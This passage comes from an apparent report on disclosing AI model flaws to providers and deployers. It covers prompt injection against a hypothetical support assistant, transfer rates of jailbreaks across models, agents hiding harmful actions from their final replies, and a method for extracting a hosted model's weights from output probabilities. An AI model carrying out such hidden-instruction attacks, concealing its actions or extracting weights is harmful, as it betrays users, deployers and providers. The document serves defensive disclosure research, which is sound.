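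Several CERT/CC analysts preferred to treat the gradient-descent problem as a general type of weakness, without a CVE identifier, because many organisations require their staff to fix anything with an identifier promptly and the only known remedy was several layers of partial protection. Their concern was reasonable, but this approach leaves deployers without a notice when adding those layers would help most.

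### A flaw in the deployer's own connections

Some flaws become harmful only because of what a deployer has attached to the model. Cattell and colleagues use prompt injection as an example. A hidden instruction may expose nothing in a basic chatbot but a great deal in one that can read a user's email or calendar. They note that Microsoft's reward programme for AI bugs excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users. The leak of other shoppers' orders would meet that test, but the model's tendency to follow the hidden instruction probably would not on its own. A researcher who reported only the tendency might therefore have the report rejected.

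The usual advice for one reporter and one vendor works well for this kind of flaw. The support firm is the vendor, and it can limit each order lookup to the logged-in shopper. The case becomes horizontal if many deployers have made the same mistake, perhaps by copying the same sample code. These deployers are hard to find one by one, like the developers of the Android apps that failed to check their connections.

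Deployers can also do a lot about flaws they cannot fix. Spring and colleagues list ways the operator of a camera system could respond without changing the model. The operator could alter the surroundings or the camera to make an attack less likely to work, monitor the system for attacks, filter the model's inputs, or limit the effects of a wrong answer. Similarly, the support firm could refuse documents from strangers, scan other documents for hidden text, look for unusual order lookups, or have a person approve any reply that contains an address. As a last resort, it can switch the assistant off. Householder's premise that deployers can do nothing before a fix is ready is therefore even less convincing for AI products than for ordinary software.

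### How to find out where a flaw is

A real flaw may fit more than one of the four cases, and a researcher can often tell which by repeating the attack while changing one part of the system at a time. For the support assistant, the researcher would open two test accounts, place fake orders and try to make the assistant reveal one account's order to the other. The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
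|---|---|---|
| Try the hidden instruction in the assistant | It reveals the other account's order in 14 of 20 attempts | The leak is repeatable |
| Give the bare model the same document and some fake orders, without the support firm's instructions | 12 of 20 | The firm's instructions are not the main cause |
| Build a small second product on the same model and try again | 11 of 20 | Other products on this model may be at risk |
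| Run the second product on another provider's model | 5 of 20 | At least one rival model shares the weakness |
| Ask the support firm to restrict lookups in a test copy | 0 of 20 | The firm can stop this leak by itself |

The leak in this example involves a hosted model, a weakness that rival models share, and a mistake in the deployer's connections. Whoever reports it should tell the support firm about the lookup and the providers about the hidden instruction. A single report to "the vendor" would not reach everyone who can act.

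The difference between 14 and 12 successes could easily be chance. The last result is more reliable than twenty attempts alone would make it, because the software now prevents the assistant from fetching the other order, whatever the model outputs. A failed attack on the bare model would be harder to interpret. The researcher might have been unlucky, tested a different version, or run into a filter that isn't applied when the product uses the model. The problem might also lie in the support firm's own instructions, for example if they included a rule to follow any directions in the shop's documents.

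The researcher needs the support firm's help with the last test, which is another reason to contact the firm early. Building the second product is also better than trying the attack on a stranger's live service, which could expose real customers and get the researcher into legal trouble.

Trying the attack on a second model can also help other providers. Bieringer and colleagues suggest reproducing the underlying cause of a flaw on a public model with unrelated data, so that other providers could test their own models without the first provider having to reveal anything confidential. This works only if the researcher has identified the cause correctly, which Bieringer and colleagues warn may be hard or impossible.

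### What a deployer gains from an early warning

Suppose the researcher reports the hidden-instruction flaw to the model provider on day 0, and the provider releases a repaired version on day 60. The support firm has pinned the old version and takes another 90 days to test the new one and move to it, so its shoppers are exposed for 60 + 90 = 150 days. If the researcher instead spends ten days on the tests and then tells the support firm, and the firm switches off order lookups by day 14, the shoppers are exposed for 14 days, which is 136 fewer.

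All these figures are assumptions. If the firm had not pinned its version, it would be safe on day 60 and the warning would save only 46 days. But a pinned firm that never hears of the flaw has no particular reason to move on day 60, and might stay on the old version until the provider withdraws it. Acting on the warning also inconveniences shoppers, who can't ask about their orders while the lookup is off. Restricting the lookup to the logged-in shopper would inconvenience them much less than removing it.

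The other cost is the risk of a leak. Suppose 100 firms use the pinned version, and the researcher warns *k* of them. There is a probability *p* that the warning leaks just after these firms have protected themselves. Let *u* be the number of firms left out, and suppose that a leak makes each remaining day *m* times as dangerous for them. The warning saves 136 days for each of the *k* firms. A leak adds the equivalent of 136 × (*m* − 1) days for each of the *u* firms. The 136 cancels, so the warning reduces the total expected exposure if

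*k* > *p* × *u* × (*m* − 1).

The leak probabilities here use the same invented 2% per party as before.

| Firms warned | Firms left out | Chance of a leak | The warning reduces total exposure if a leak makes each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 2% | less than 1.5 times as dangerous |
| 20 | 80 | 33% | less than 1.8 times as dangerous |
| 100 | 0 | 87% | any number of times as dangerous |

These limits are strict enough that even warning one firm can do more harm than good if a leak would give criminals a powerful new attack. Warning everyone is safe in this model, even though a leak is likely, because nobody is left to attack. In practice, the researcher can rarely find everyone, and some of those warned will not act.

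The model is also pessimistic because it assumes that the firms left out learn nothing from the leak. If the news led them to switch off the feature within four days, they would be exposed for four more days instead of 136. They would then be better off with the leak unless it made each day more than 34 times as dangerous. A leak is most dangerous to deployers that never hear about it or cannot respond. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* similarly warns that knowledge of a vulnerability can help attackers if deployers are "left without recourse".

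A researcher can reduce *m* by choosing what to put in the warning. An attacker learns little from a mitigation such as "Let the assistant look up only the logged-in shopper's orders", because it is common knowledge that models sometimes follow hidden instructions. An attacker learns much more from the exact text that defeats a particular model. The researcher could therefore sensibly send the working attack to the provider and the mitigation to deployers. But a hint can be enough for a capable searcher, as Chainguard's discovery of the PHP flaw showed. Some deployers will also want the attack so they can check that their mitigation works. A harmless version that makes the assistant print a fixed word would help them, but an attacker could replace the word.

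Secrecy is less useful if outsiders are likely to find the same flaw. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large software projects that keep them private for at most 90 days, describes these processes as "bursting at the seams" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). In an earlier message, which Jacob (2026) quotes in the same discussion, Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything a researcher had found with a language model. Stanley was writing about software bugs, but people can also use language models to search for weaknesses in other models. If attackers probably already know about a flaw, a delay in notifying deployers does them more harm.

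### Whether AI flaws need their own disclosure process

CERT/CC's analysts were unsure at first how much would have to change. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in learning algorithms or individual trained models received CVE identifiers, and found that the existing rules would allow it. They expected trained models to add at most several hundred identifiers a year to a catalogue that was growing by about 20,000 a year. But the usual severity score didn't work well. The gradient-descent flaw scored 10, the maximum, because the worst plausible outcome included a car crash. AI researchers also tended to publish attacks without warning anyone, which conflicts with coordinated disclosure. The team didn't recommend for or against assigning identifiers.

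Householder and eight colleagues followed this in August 2024 with a paper on lessons from coordinating AI cases. Bieringer and colleagues cite it among works that find AI vulnerabilities fundamentally different from others, but CERT/CC still handles such cases through its ordinary process. According to Carnegie Mellon University, reports from FLARE-AI, a new reporting platform, can enter the same system that CERT/CC uses for software. McIlvenny says that CERT/CC can then issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes so that affected vendors, integrators and users all know about a flaw. This seems optimistic about deployers. Spring and colleagues explain that security teams usually find vulnerable software by matching product versions against a catalogue, and that proprietary products rarely reveal which model they contain. The shop therefore cannot look up the model behind its support product,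 though the support firm can if it thinks to.

Cattell and colleagues want a separate process, partly because everyone expects models to make mistakes. With a spam filter, the flaw worth reporting is an easy and repeatable way past it, rather than one email that gets through. Under their proposal, the vendor publishes a detailed model card describing the model's purpose and the known problems the vendor doesn't plan to solve. A user who finds behaviour that violates the card submits examples, and the vendor accepts or rejects the report. The user can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the vendor's private data.

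The panel would help a researcher whose report the provider had dismissed. The model card is a bigger problem for products built on the model, because a provider can write one that excludes the flaws its deployers will inherit. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the French company Mistral intended one of its models as a base for other systems, and that this purpose makes many flaws unreportable. They propose a "common use" clause, which would extend the card to any use that enough people had adopted. Customer support would probably qualify, but an unusual use in a hospital might not. Even a successful report would involve only the user, the vendor and perhaps the panel, so somebody would still have to warn the other deployers.

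AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* describes the proposal as the minimum set of changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning, and says it is mostly untested. A trial followed at DEF CON 32, a hackers' conference, where participants earned rewards for showing that a model violated its model card. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* reports that they liked the exercise, but concludes that judging flaws against a documented "contract" for each model "doesn't scale". One report might require changes to the card, the tests and the model, and few companies could manage this by hand. The article instead favours a shared list of uses and restrictions, with standard tests for each. It still supports public notices, because downstream developers need them to reduce the effects of a flaw.

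Bieringer and colleagues go furthest, arguing that attempts to apply existing reporting methods to AI security are "doomed to fail". Their reasons include many of the difficulties above, such as weaknesses that affect most models, causes that are hard to trace, and immature defences. Since the general weaknesses are already known, they propose collecting evidence of which ones attackers use. They also suggest that organisations share harmful inputs in batches to help providers strengthen their next models, and that an independent body receive the reports.

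Given these arguments, AI disclosure will seldom end with a complete fix, but calling it "doomed" is too strong. Disclosure can succeed without a fix if it leads the support firm to restrict its order lookups. Several of the proposals, including version numbers, component lists and a trusted recipient for reports, also have close equivalents in software security. The batches are newer, but they would mainly help providers. A deployer can't retrain a hosted model on a thousand harmful prompts, and would have to wait for the batch before learning about any of them.

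CSET gives more attention to deployers. Because patches for machine-learning systems are often partial and expensive, it expects more of the responsibility for security to fall on users and their security teams. It therefore argues that disclosures should emphasise mitigations and inform users as well as vendors. Its description of attacks on machine learning as brittle, and more useful as warnings than as practical threats, is out of date. The payment messages that subverted Bunq's assistant were plain text that a stranger could send. That strengthens the case for informing users. CSET's recommendation that disclosures include working examples is harder to accept before the public advisory, because a leaked example could seriously harm firms that had not been notified.

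Others see no need for a special process. Lawfare's *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* cites an argument by Andrew Grotto, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci that AI risks are extensions of other digital risks unless proven otherwise. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, likewise recommends applying existing disclosure policies to AI, partly because too many organisations adopt AI without knowing its weaknesses. Most participants at a workshop that CSET and Stanford held in July 2022 took a more cautious version of this view. They wanted researchers and companies to experiment with extending existing security processes, and organisations that deploy AI to share information about threats. Lawfare also objects to leaving AI out of the rules altogether, because people have long treated it as exempt from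 existing law unless a policy names it.

Those who would extend the existing process have the better argument about whom to notify. Researchers already report shared flaws to several vendors, and coordinators already look for affected vendors who haven't been identified. A separate process might help settle whether a model's biased answers count as a flaw, but the support firm's leak violates an ordinary security policy and needs no new category. The timing of notification does need to change. Deployers usually hear about a flaw when a fix is ready, but a fix for a model may come late or never. They could hear as soon as there is a mitigation they can apply, provided the warning does not give attackers a working attack.

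## Experiments on how far a model flaw spreads

A researcher who finds a flaw in one model can rarely test every other model, let alone every product, so they must partly guess where else the flaw exists when deciding whether to tell one provider or a dozen. Experiments can improve that guess. In most of them, researchers take attacks that worked on one model and try them on others. If an attack works again, they say it has transferred.

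### From one model to another

In 2023 Zou and colleagues ran an automated search on small open-weight models to find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce content its provider has tried to block. When they tried several jailbreaks for each harmful request, they succeeded with 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the search and tested the results on 13 open models. Their jailbreaks also worked on GPT-3.5, but many failed on other models, even when moved from one size of Llama 2 to another. They drew few conclusions about commercial models, because the owners might have patched them or added filters without announcing it.

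Computer-generated attacks of this type now seem to work mostly on models related to the one they were developed on. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that prompt injections developed on a small Qwen model worked 25–36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, at most 8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher with only this kind of attack would have little reason to alert OpenAI or Anthropic.

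Attacks written by people often work on more models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 to make AI agents (systems that can take actions such as buying something) break their rules. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Instructions hidden in outside material worked 27% of the time, compared with 6% for instructions typed into the chat, which is a concern for products like the support assistant. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15–50% of attacks transferred between models.

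A later competition tested only hidden instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which usually meant that the agent did something harmful and left no sign of it in its final reply. The team reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models. Their success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, and depended heavily on which model an attack had first worked on.

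| Model on which the attacks first worked | How often they worked on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81%, depending on the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Someone who breaks one of the most resistant models should therefore expect the same attack to work on many others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary from the US government centre that helped with the analysis, also emphasises this. However, the top row is based on only 44 attacks. Competitors could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. But some attacks failed when the team reran them on the model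 they had originally broken, so a single failed transfer may be due to chance.

The organisers gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the whole collection of thousands of attacks to CAISI and its British counterpart. A company therefore doesn't automatically hear about an attack on a rival's closed model, even though the table suggests the attack may well work on the company's own models. The organisers also published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Choosing these was a sensible way to protect the closed models, but it didn't protect people who run Qwen.

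Two tests from late 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how often attacks transfer between models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) started with web pages that had compromised agents running one small Qwen model in at least two of three attempts. The same pages compromised agents running a Gemma model and a Muse model more than 80% of the time in each of the 42 combinations of agent, model and defence. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed attacks that people had written to make a payment agent send money to the wrong recipient. Only 73 of the 2,809 attacks worked on any of 14 current models, and only one worked on five.

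The first test used only pages that had already worked repeatedly, while Uchibeke used every attack people had tried, even those that failed. This doesn't fully explain the difference in transfer rates, because transfer was rare even among Uchibeke's 73 successful attacks. Uchibeke also tested much stronger models. Transfer rates in 2026 range from almost zero to over 90%, and an average of them would not help anyone decide whom to notify.

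*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models in all 380 ordered pairs. Jailbreaks always transferred well between models that represented text in very similar ways internally, and sometimes between dissimilar models too. A researcher can therefore start with the most similar models but can't rule out the rest.

### From a model to products and fine-tuned copies

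A product's own instructions, filters and software might stop an attack that works on the model alone. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* gives results from November 2024 for 17 popular consumer applications. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. For each type of attack, its testers wrote five prompts and tried each five times. Every application was vulnerable to at least one attack. Single messages obtained harmful content in 21–28% of attempts, depending on the kind of content, and longer conversations did so in 40–55%. Attempts to extract personal data almost never worked.

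Unit 42 had expected the applications to have strong safeguards of their own, but its results suggest that many did not. The results are weaker evidence on whether the applications inherited flaws from their models, because the testers did not try the same attacks on the bare models. They also kept the products anonymous, so nobody else can check whether the ones that failed together shared a model. The success rates are now two years old, and most of these products have probably replaced the models they used then. It is still useful to know that one application leaked training data in response to an attack that no longer worked on most of the others. Unit 42 suspected that products on older or private models might remain at risk, and the makers of such products are the ones most likely to need a warning that everyone else considers outdated.

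*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that testers still concentrate on models and neglect the systems around them. This has begun to change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty, run by the company behind the earlier agent competitions, for attacks on agents running with the software that surrounds them in real use.

Uchibeke's experiment shows how much that software can matter. It ran the same attacks on the same models twice, once with a simple program that checked each payment against a list of permitted recipients and once without. In the settings where only some recipients were allowed, the agents paid a forbidden one in 140 of 76,842 tests without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. The models requested payments about equally often either way, so the check must have made the difference. Uchibeke's company sells such checks, and the bank was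 simulated, but the result is what one would expect from a program whose decisions don't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. If two deployers use the same flawed model, the one without such a check may be the only one that needs an urgent warning.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model may not remove its weaknesses. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested eight models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters, each with five fine-tuned descendants. They developed jailbreaks using the original model and four of its descendants, then tried them on the fifth. On average, 63–89% worked, depending on the original model. Only 9–40% worked when they used an adapted version of the 2023 search, so the apparent rate of inheritance depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Jailbreaks from a model's own ancestor also transferred better than those from unrelated models.

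Further changes did not help much. In one set of descendants, additional training on human feedback lowered the average success rate from 75% to 67%, and compressing the models to run on cheaper hardware made little difference. The descendants were trained on public collections of general instructions, mathematics and code, so a hospital that trained a model extensively on its own records might get a different result. The experiment also did not cover leaks like the one in the support assistant. But anyone who runs a fine-tuned copy of a model with a known flaw should assume that the copy has it too until tests suggest otherwise, and a notice addressed only to users of the original would not reach these people.

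### From a repaired model to the products that use it

A provider's update can also break products that use the model, sometimes without warning. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists lower accuracy, refusals of requests that the model used to answer, and output that a product's software can't read.

Such losses are common even when the new model is better overall. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions and tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The newer model had the higher total score in six of the nine comparisons, but even in those six its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points on 4–8% of the items. With so many attempts per item, chance is an unlikely explanation. On the latest upgrade, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, but almost all of that drop disappeared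 when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Such differences might stop a program that expects an exact format from working, even if a person reading the answers might never notice them.

When a model is updated, deployers are especially likely to lose behaviour they never explicitly asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that performance fell in 23% of cases when GPT-4o and Llama 3 were updated. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt had left unstated. One update made GPT-4o 14% less likely, on average, to mention customer support information. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports losses across six model families when newer models used the same prompt to judge search results. The worst losses followed major redesigns.

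These were ordinary upgrades. A narrow security fix might change less of a model's behaviour, but it might still change something a product depends on. For instance, a model trained to ignore instructions in documents could stop following the shop's own returns procedure. Deployers therefore need notice of the fix as well as the flaw, preferably with time to test it.

Developers who are notified may still not act in time. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the provider had shut the old model down. The median change came 158 days after the retirement was announced, so the imaginary support firm, which took 90 days to move to a repaired model, would have been faster than most. Some applications failed without any visible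 error, including one for identifying breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Longer notice seems to help. For Anthropic's models, which had 60–114 days' notice, 89% of the changes were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice. The difference may not be due to notice alone, because moving off the OpenAI service required rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan. For another OpenAI model, 97% of the changes were late despite six months' notice. Late changes were not all emergencies, since about 40% repaired something in use and others replaced code that people may no longer have been running. The projects were also public ones on GitHub, which may be less carefully maintained than a bank's software.

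Kim also found that applications with their own fine-tuned models needed a median of almost 700 new lines of code, compared with six for applications that only sent prompts. Owners of applications with fine-tuned models therefore need the longest warning. Emails failed to reach the right people when a contractor had opened the account, and several developers learned of a retirement from an error message. Kim suggests putting warnings in the model's responses to the application, where they would reach whoever now maintains it.

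### How long the notification list should be

Suppose a researcher has an attack on one provider's model and thinks it has a 10% chance of working on each of ten others. If those chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one other provider is affected. Using the earlier invented rate of 2% per party, telling all eleven would carry about a 20% risk of a leak. That risk seems worth accepting for a serious flaw. The case for telling everyone is much stronger if the attack came from a highly resistant model, because the chance of transfer may then be closer to 50% than 10%.

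For a weaker case, the researcher can test first and tell only the providers of models on which the attack works. The other models may still be vulnerable. If an attack fails 60 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 5%, but only for that wording and that version of the model. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one template with small changes succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A report should therefore list models on which the attack failed as "tested without success", not "unaffected", and their providers should still receive the report if the possible harm is great.

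Transfer is a poor reason to add thousands of deployers to a confidential list. Competitors in that experiment could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers usually lack. Some products also have checks that would stop the attack, though an outsider can't tell which ones do. Judging by Cen and colleagues' counts, several large providers would have thousands of deployers between them, far too many for an embargo. The confidential list can reasonably include the affected providers and the few deployers whose products the researcher has tested or knows to be dangerously exposed.

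The list of people to notify about the fix is longer than the list for the flaw, but easier to manage. Every deployer using the affected model needs to know that the model's behaviour will change and when, including deployers whose products were never at risk. The provider can tell them this without describing the attack.

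## Cases of one flaw reported to many providers

Notifying even a short confidential list of companies takes work, because each has its own way of receiving reports and some will deny that there is a flaw. A few researchers have described the process in enough detail to show which companies were told before the public and how much time they had. Most of these cases resemble CERT/CC's horizontal ones, in which each vendor has to make its own repair. The flaws are in places as different as programming tools, graphics chips and the encrypted traffic between a chatbot and its user.

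### Bad Characters and Trojan Source

*Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes two attacks that use characters people cannot see or tell apart. The first, Bad Characters, could make a translation program mistranslate a sentence, or a filter for abusive language let it through, even though the sentence looked normal to a reader. Boucher's group at Cambridge reported this flaw to four suppliers of language systems.

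The second attack, Trojan Source, applied the idea to programming. Some invisible characters make a computer display text from right to left, as Arabic and Hebrew require. In source code, they can rearrange what appears on the screen, so that a reviewer reads different instructions from the ones the compiler turns into a working program.

The group identified Trojan Source on June 26, 2021. Between July 25 and August 4, it sent a two-page summary with suggested mitigations to 13 companies and open-source organisations. Five paid an outside platform to receive reports, and the other eight used their own web forms or email addresses. The platforms often replied within hours but closed many reports as harmless, because they mostly looked for familiar kinds of fault. Boucher got further by asking for a full-time employee of the company to read the report. Some companies that handled their own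 reports also stalled, and in those cases it helped to write to someone the group already knew.

On September 9 the group asked CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC accepted the case the same day, gave the vendors a shared message board and contacted more vendors. Boucher counts 19 recipients including those CERT/CC added, while *Trojan Source*, the group's research paper, gives 19 plus three that CERT/CC added. On October 18 the group also wrote to a private mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems. The list allows at most 14 days of secrecy. Two days before publication on November 1, the group sent a draft to two security blogs and a technology news site.

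The first recipients therefore had 99 days to prepare, any that CERT/CC added had at most 53, and the operating-system teams had 14. Journalists had two days' notice, and most of the programmers who used the affected tools had none.

All 19 suppliers counted in the paper confirmed receiving the report, and nine committed to a patch. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, websites where programmers store and read code, began showing the invisible characters. The Rust compiler had a warning ready on the day of publication, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, added one later. The team behind Julia, a scientific programming language, had no advance notice but fixed its compiler by following the published paper's recommendation. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug", arguing that the attack deceived reviewers and that the Java team did not make code review tools.

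Oracle had a point, but the maker of an editor could just as reasonably blame the compiler. Either tool can block the attack, so each side can leave the job to the other. The model provider and the support firm could similarly blame each other for the assistant's leak. Boucher's group told both sides, and a Java programmer whose compiler never changed could still see a warning on GitHub. Telling both sides seems right for AI products too.

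*Talking Trojan* (2022), by Boucher and Ross Anderson, treats the case as a natural experiment, because so many organisations received the same report at about the same time. It compares companies with non-profit projects, and firms that managed their own response with firms that outsourced it. Boucher reports that, among the 19 organisations, those with a reward programme were more likely to use an outside platform (a correlation of 0.65), and commercial firms were more likely to pay a reward (0.46). The sample is small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from 0.01 to 0.76, so the true relationship could be negligible or strong. The organisations also chose whether to use a platform, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

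Rewards can also affect whom researchers notify first. Five organisations paid a total of $11,232 for Trojan Source reports. Companies typically pay nothing for a report that comes through CERT/CC, so a researcher has a reason to write to the paying companies first and involve a coordinator later. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), a blog post about the study, calls this conflict of incentives potentially dangerous. The first direct reports went out 46 days before CERT/CC was notified, though Boucher does not suggest that money determined the order. A researcher who hopes for a reward from one model provider has the same reason to notify its rivals later.

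None of the vendors issued a CVE identifier, so the group asked MITRE, which sponsors the CVE programme, and received two the same day. Boucher noticed that recipients were clearly more interested after the identifiers were added to existing conversations, and found this slightly surprising because they were so easy to get. This gives some support to the CERT/CC analysts who expected an identifier for the gradient-descent flaw to put pressure on organisations to act, which is useful if there is something those organisations can do.

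The flaw stayed secret until the planned date, but it nearly got out earlier. The group had GitHub search more than a billion changes to public code for signs of the attack, and found that two recipients of the confidential report had been testing the technique in public. An embargo can evidently fail through carelessness as well as deliberate leaks.

### LeftoverLocals

Graphics chips do most of the computation for language models. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports that some of these chips did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so a second program on the same machine could copy the data the first left there. On one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked for each question to a small open-weight model, enough to reconstruct the model's answer closely. Reading the memory took fewer than ten lines of code, though reconstructing the answer took more work.

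Sorensen and Khlaaf worked at Trail of Bits, a security company that sent its report straight to a coordinator, CERT/CC, on September 8, 2023. Three days later, CERT/CC began contacting vendors and set December 11 as a preliminary publication date. AMD acknowledged the report on September 14 and Qualcomm on September 15. NVIDIA replied on September 29 that its chips were not affected. In November, vendors asked for more time, and Trail of Bits moved publication to January 16, 2024. By its count, the vendors had 125 days before publication.

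The list of recipients grew during those months. On September 22 the report went to Khronos, an industry group that writes standards for programming graphics chips. Google, Microsoft and other software companies downstream of the chip makers joined the list later, and including them was useful. Google prepared a ChromeOS release with mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm chips, due on the day of publication. It also found the flaw in some Imagination chips, although Sorensen and Khlaaf had tested an Imagination chip and found nothing.

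Google's discovery came only two days before publication. Imagination had already released a fix in December, so the timing did little harm, but it might have been serious for a vendor that had not started on one. A downstream company may see the flaw in versions or settings that neither the finder nor the maker has tested, which is a good reason to notify a few large deployers early when a flaw affects many models.

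Apple did not reply until January 13, three days before the embargo ended, but it had already begun fixing the flaw. When the researchers repeated their tests on January 10, an iPad that had leaked before no longer did, although a MacBook Air still leaked. Intel never replied, but neither of the Intel chips that the researchers tested showed the flaw. By February 1, Qualcomm had patched some devices and AMD was still considering mitigations.

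Anyone running a model on a shared machine with one of these chips could have protected the model by no longer sharing the machine. Sorensen and Khlaaf call this a blunt mitigation, but it required no help from the chip maker. Many users could not follow their other suggestion, to rewrite the code that runs on the chip so that it clears its own memory, because that code is often deep inside other people's software. They name no small operators among those told early. There would have been too many small operators to tell in confidence, but CERT/CC could have included a few cloud companies that rented out shared machines.

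### The extraction of part of a model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed how a paying customer could work out some of a hosted model's weights from its answers. To choose its next word or word fragment, a model scores every fragment in its vocabulary. It computes all these scores, perhaps 100,000 of them, from a much shorter list of internal numbers, perhaps 2,048.

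If an attacker collects the full set of scores for each of thousands of different prompts, the first 2,048 sets will usually be independent of each other, and each later set will be a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can therefore find the length of the internal list by counting the independent sets. With more algebra, the attacker can recover the model's final layer of weights, apart from a transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

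Commercial services did not show customers all the scores, but some showed the probabilities of the most likely fragments and let customers raise or lower the scores of fragments they chose. The team could reconstruct the missing scores by repeating the same question with different adjustments. It recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20, and estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

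Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew was vulnerable. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable, because a variant of the attack might work on them. Telling these services too gives them a chance to look for a variant before an attacker does. The team disclosed more widely than the organisers of the 2026 agent competition, who did not share attacks on rivals' closed models.

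The team also obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the weights, confirmed the results with OpenAI and then deleted the data. Asking first made sense because the final test meant taking something the company regarded as secret. Asking was probably easier for this team than it would be for an outsider, since most of its members worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI. The paper's summary of the disclosure gives no dates, so readers can't tell from it how long any service had to prepare.

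OpenAI and Google both changed their services to make the attack harder. Deployers had little need to hear about the attack in advance, because the secret at risk belonged to the provider. But deployers whose products depended on adjusting scores and reading the resulting probabilities needed notice of the change, because it might have stopped those products from working.

### CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks

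CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), published on April 25, 2025, gives the date each listed provider received notice. Two people had each reported a jailbreak that worked on many chatbots with almost the same wording.

| Provider | Date of notice | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
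| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes, dated March 27 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |

X had 17 days, about a third as long as the first five companies. The note gives no reason for the difference. CERT/CC may have had trouble finding the right contact, or someone may have tested X's Grok later than the other chatbots. A provider might be able to add a filter to a hosted model in that time, but it would be much less likely to finish retraining the model and checking the result.

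In its statement, DeepSeek called the first report a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its model's protections. The vendor list marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by this jailbreak, but the main text names it among the affected services. Apparently the text records whether the jailbreak worked, while the list reflects whether the company accepted it as a vulnerability. A deployer that looked up its provider in the list could easily conclude that the jailbreak did not work there.

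According to the other six entries, CERT/CC has received no statement, but the main text reports that various affected vendors provided statements and altered their services, so an empty entry does not prove that a company was silent. CERT/CC's earlier note about a jailbreak of one provider's model, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), has the same inconsistency. OpenAI received notice of that jailbreak on December 16, 2024, 45 days before publication. The text quotes an OpenAI spokesperson and reports that the company has mitigated the flaw, yet OpenAI's entry shows no statement and gives its status as unknown.

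The inconsistency matters more for VU#667211 because its text does not identify the vendors that made changes. A deployer could not tell whether its provider had fixed the model it was using. CERT/CC's data file for the note also lists no CVE identifier, so a security team that searched only by CVE would have missed the note.

Microsoft is missing from the vendor list, although, according to the text, both jailbreaks affected its Copilot assistant. Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so Microsoft was the closest thing to an application deployer in this case. It may still have been notified. The list contains no application deployers, and the "Solution" section has no advice for them.

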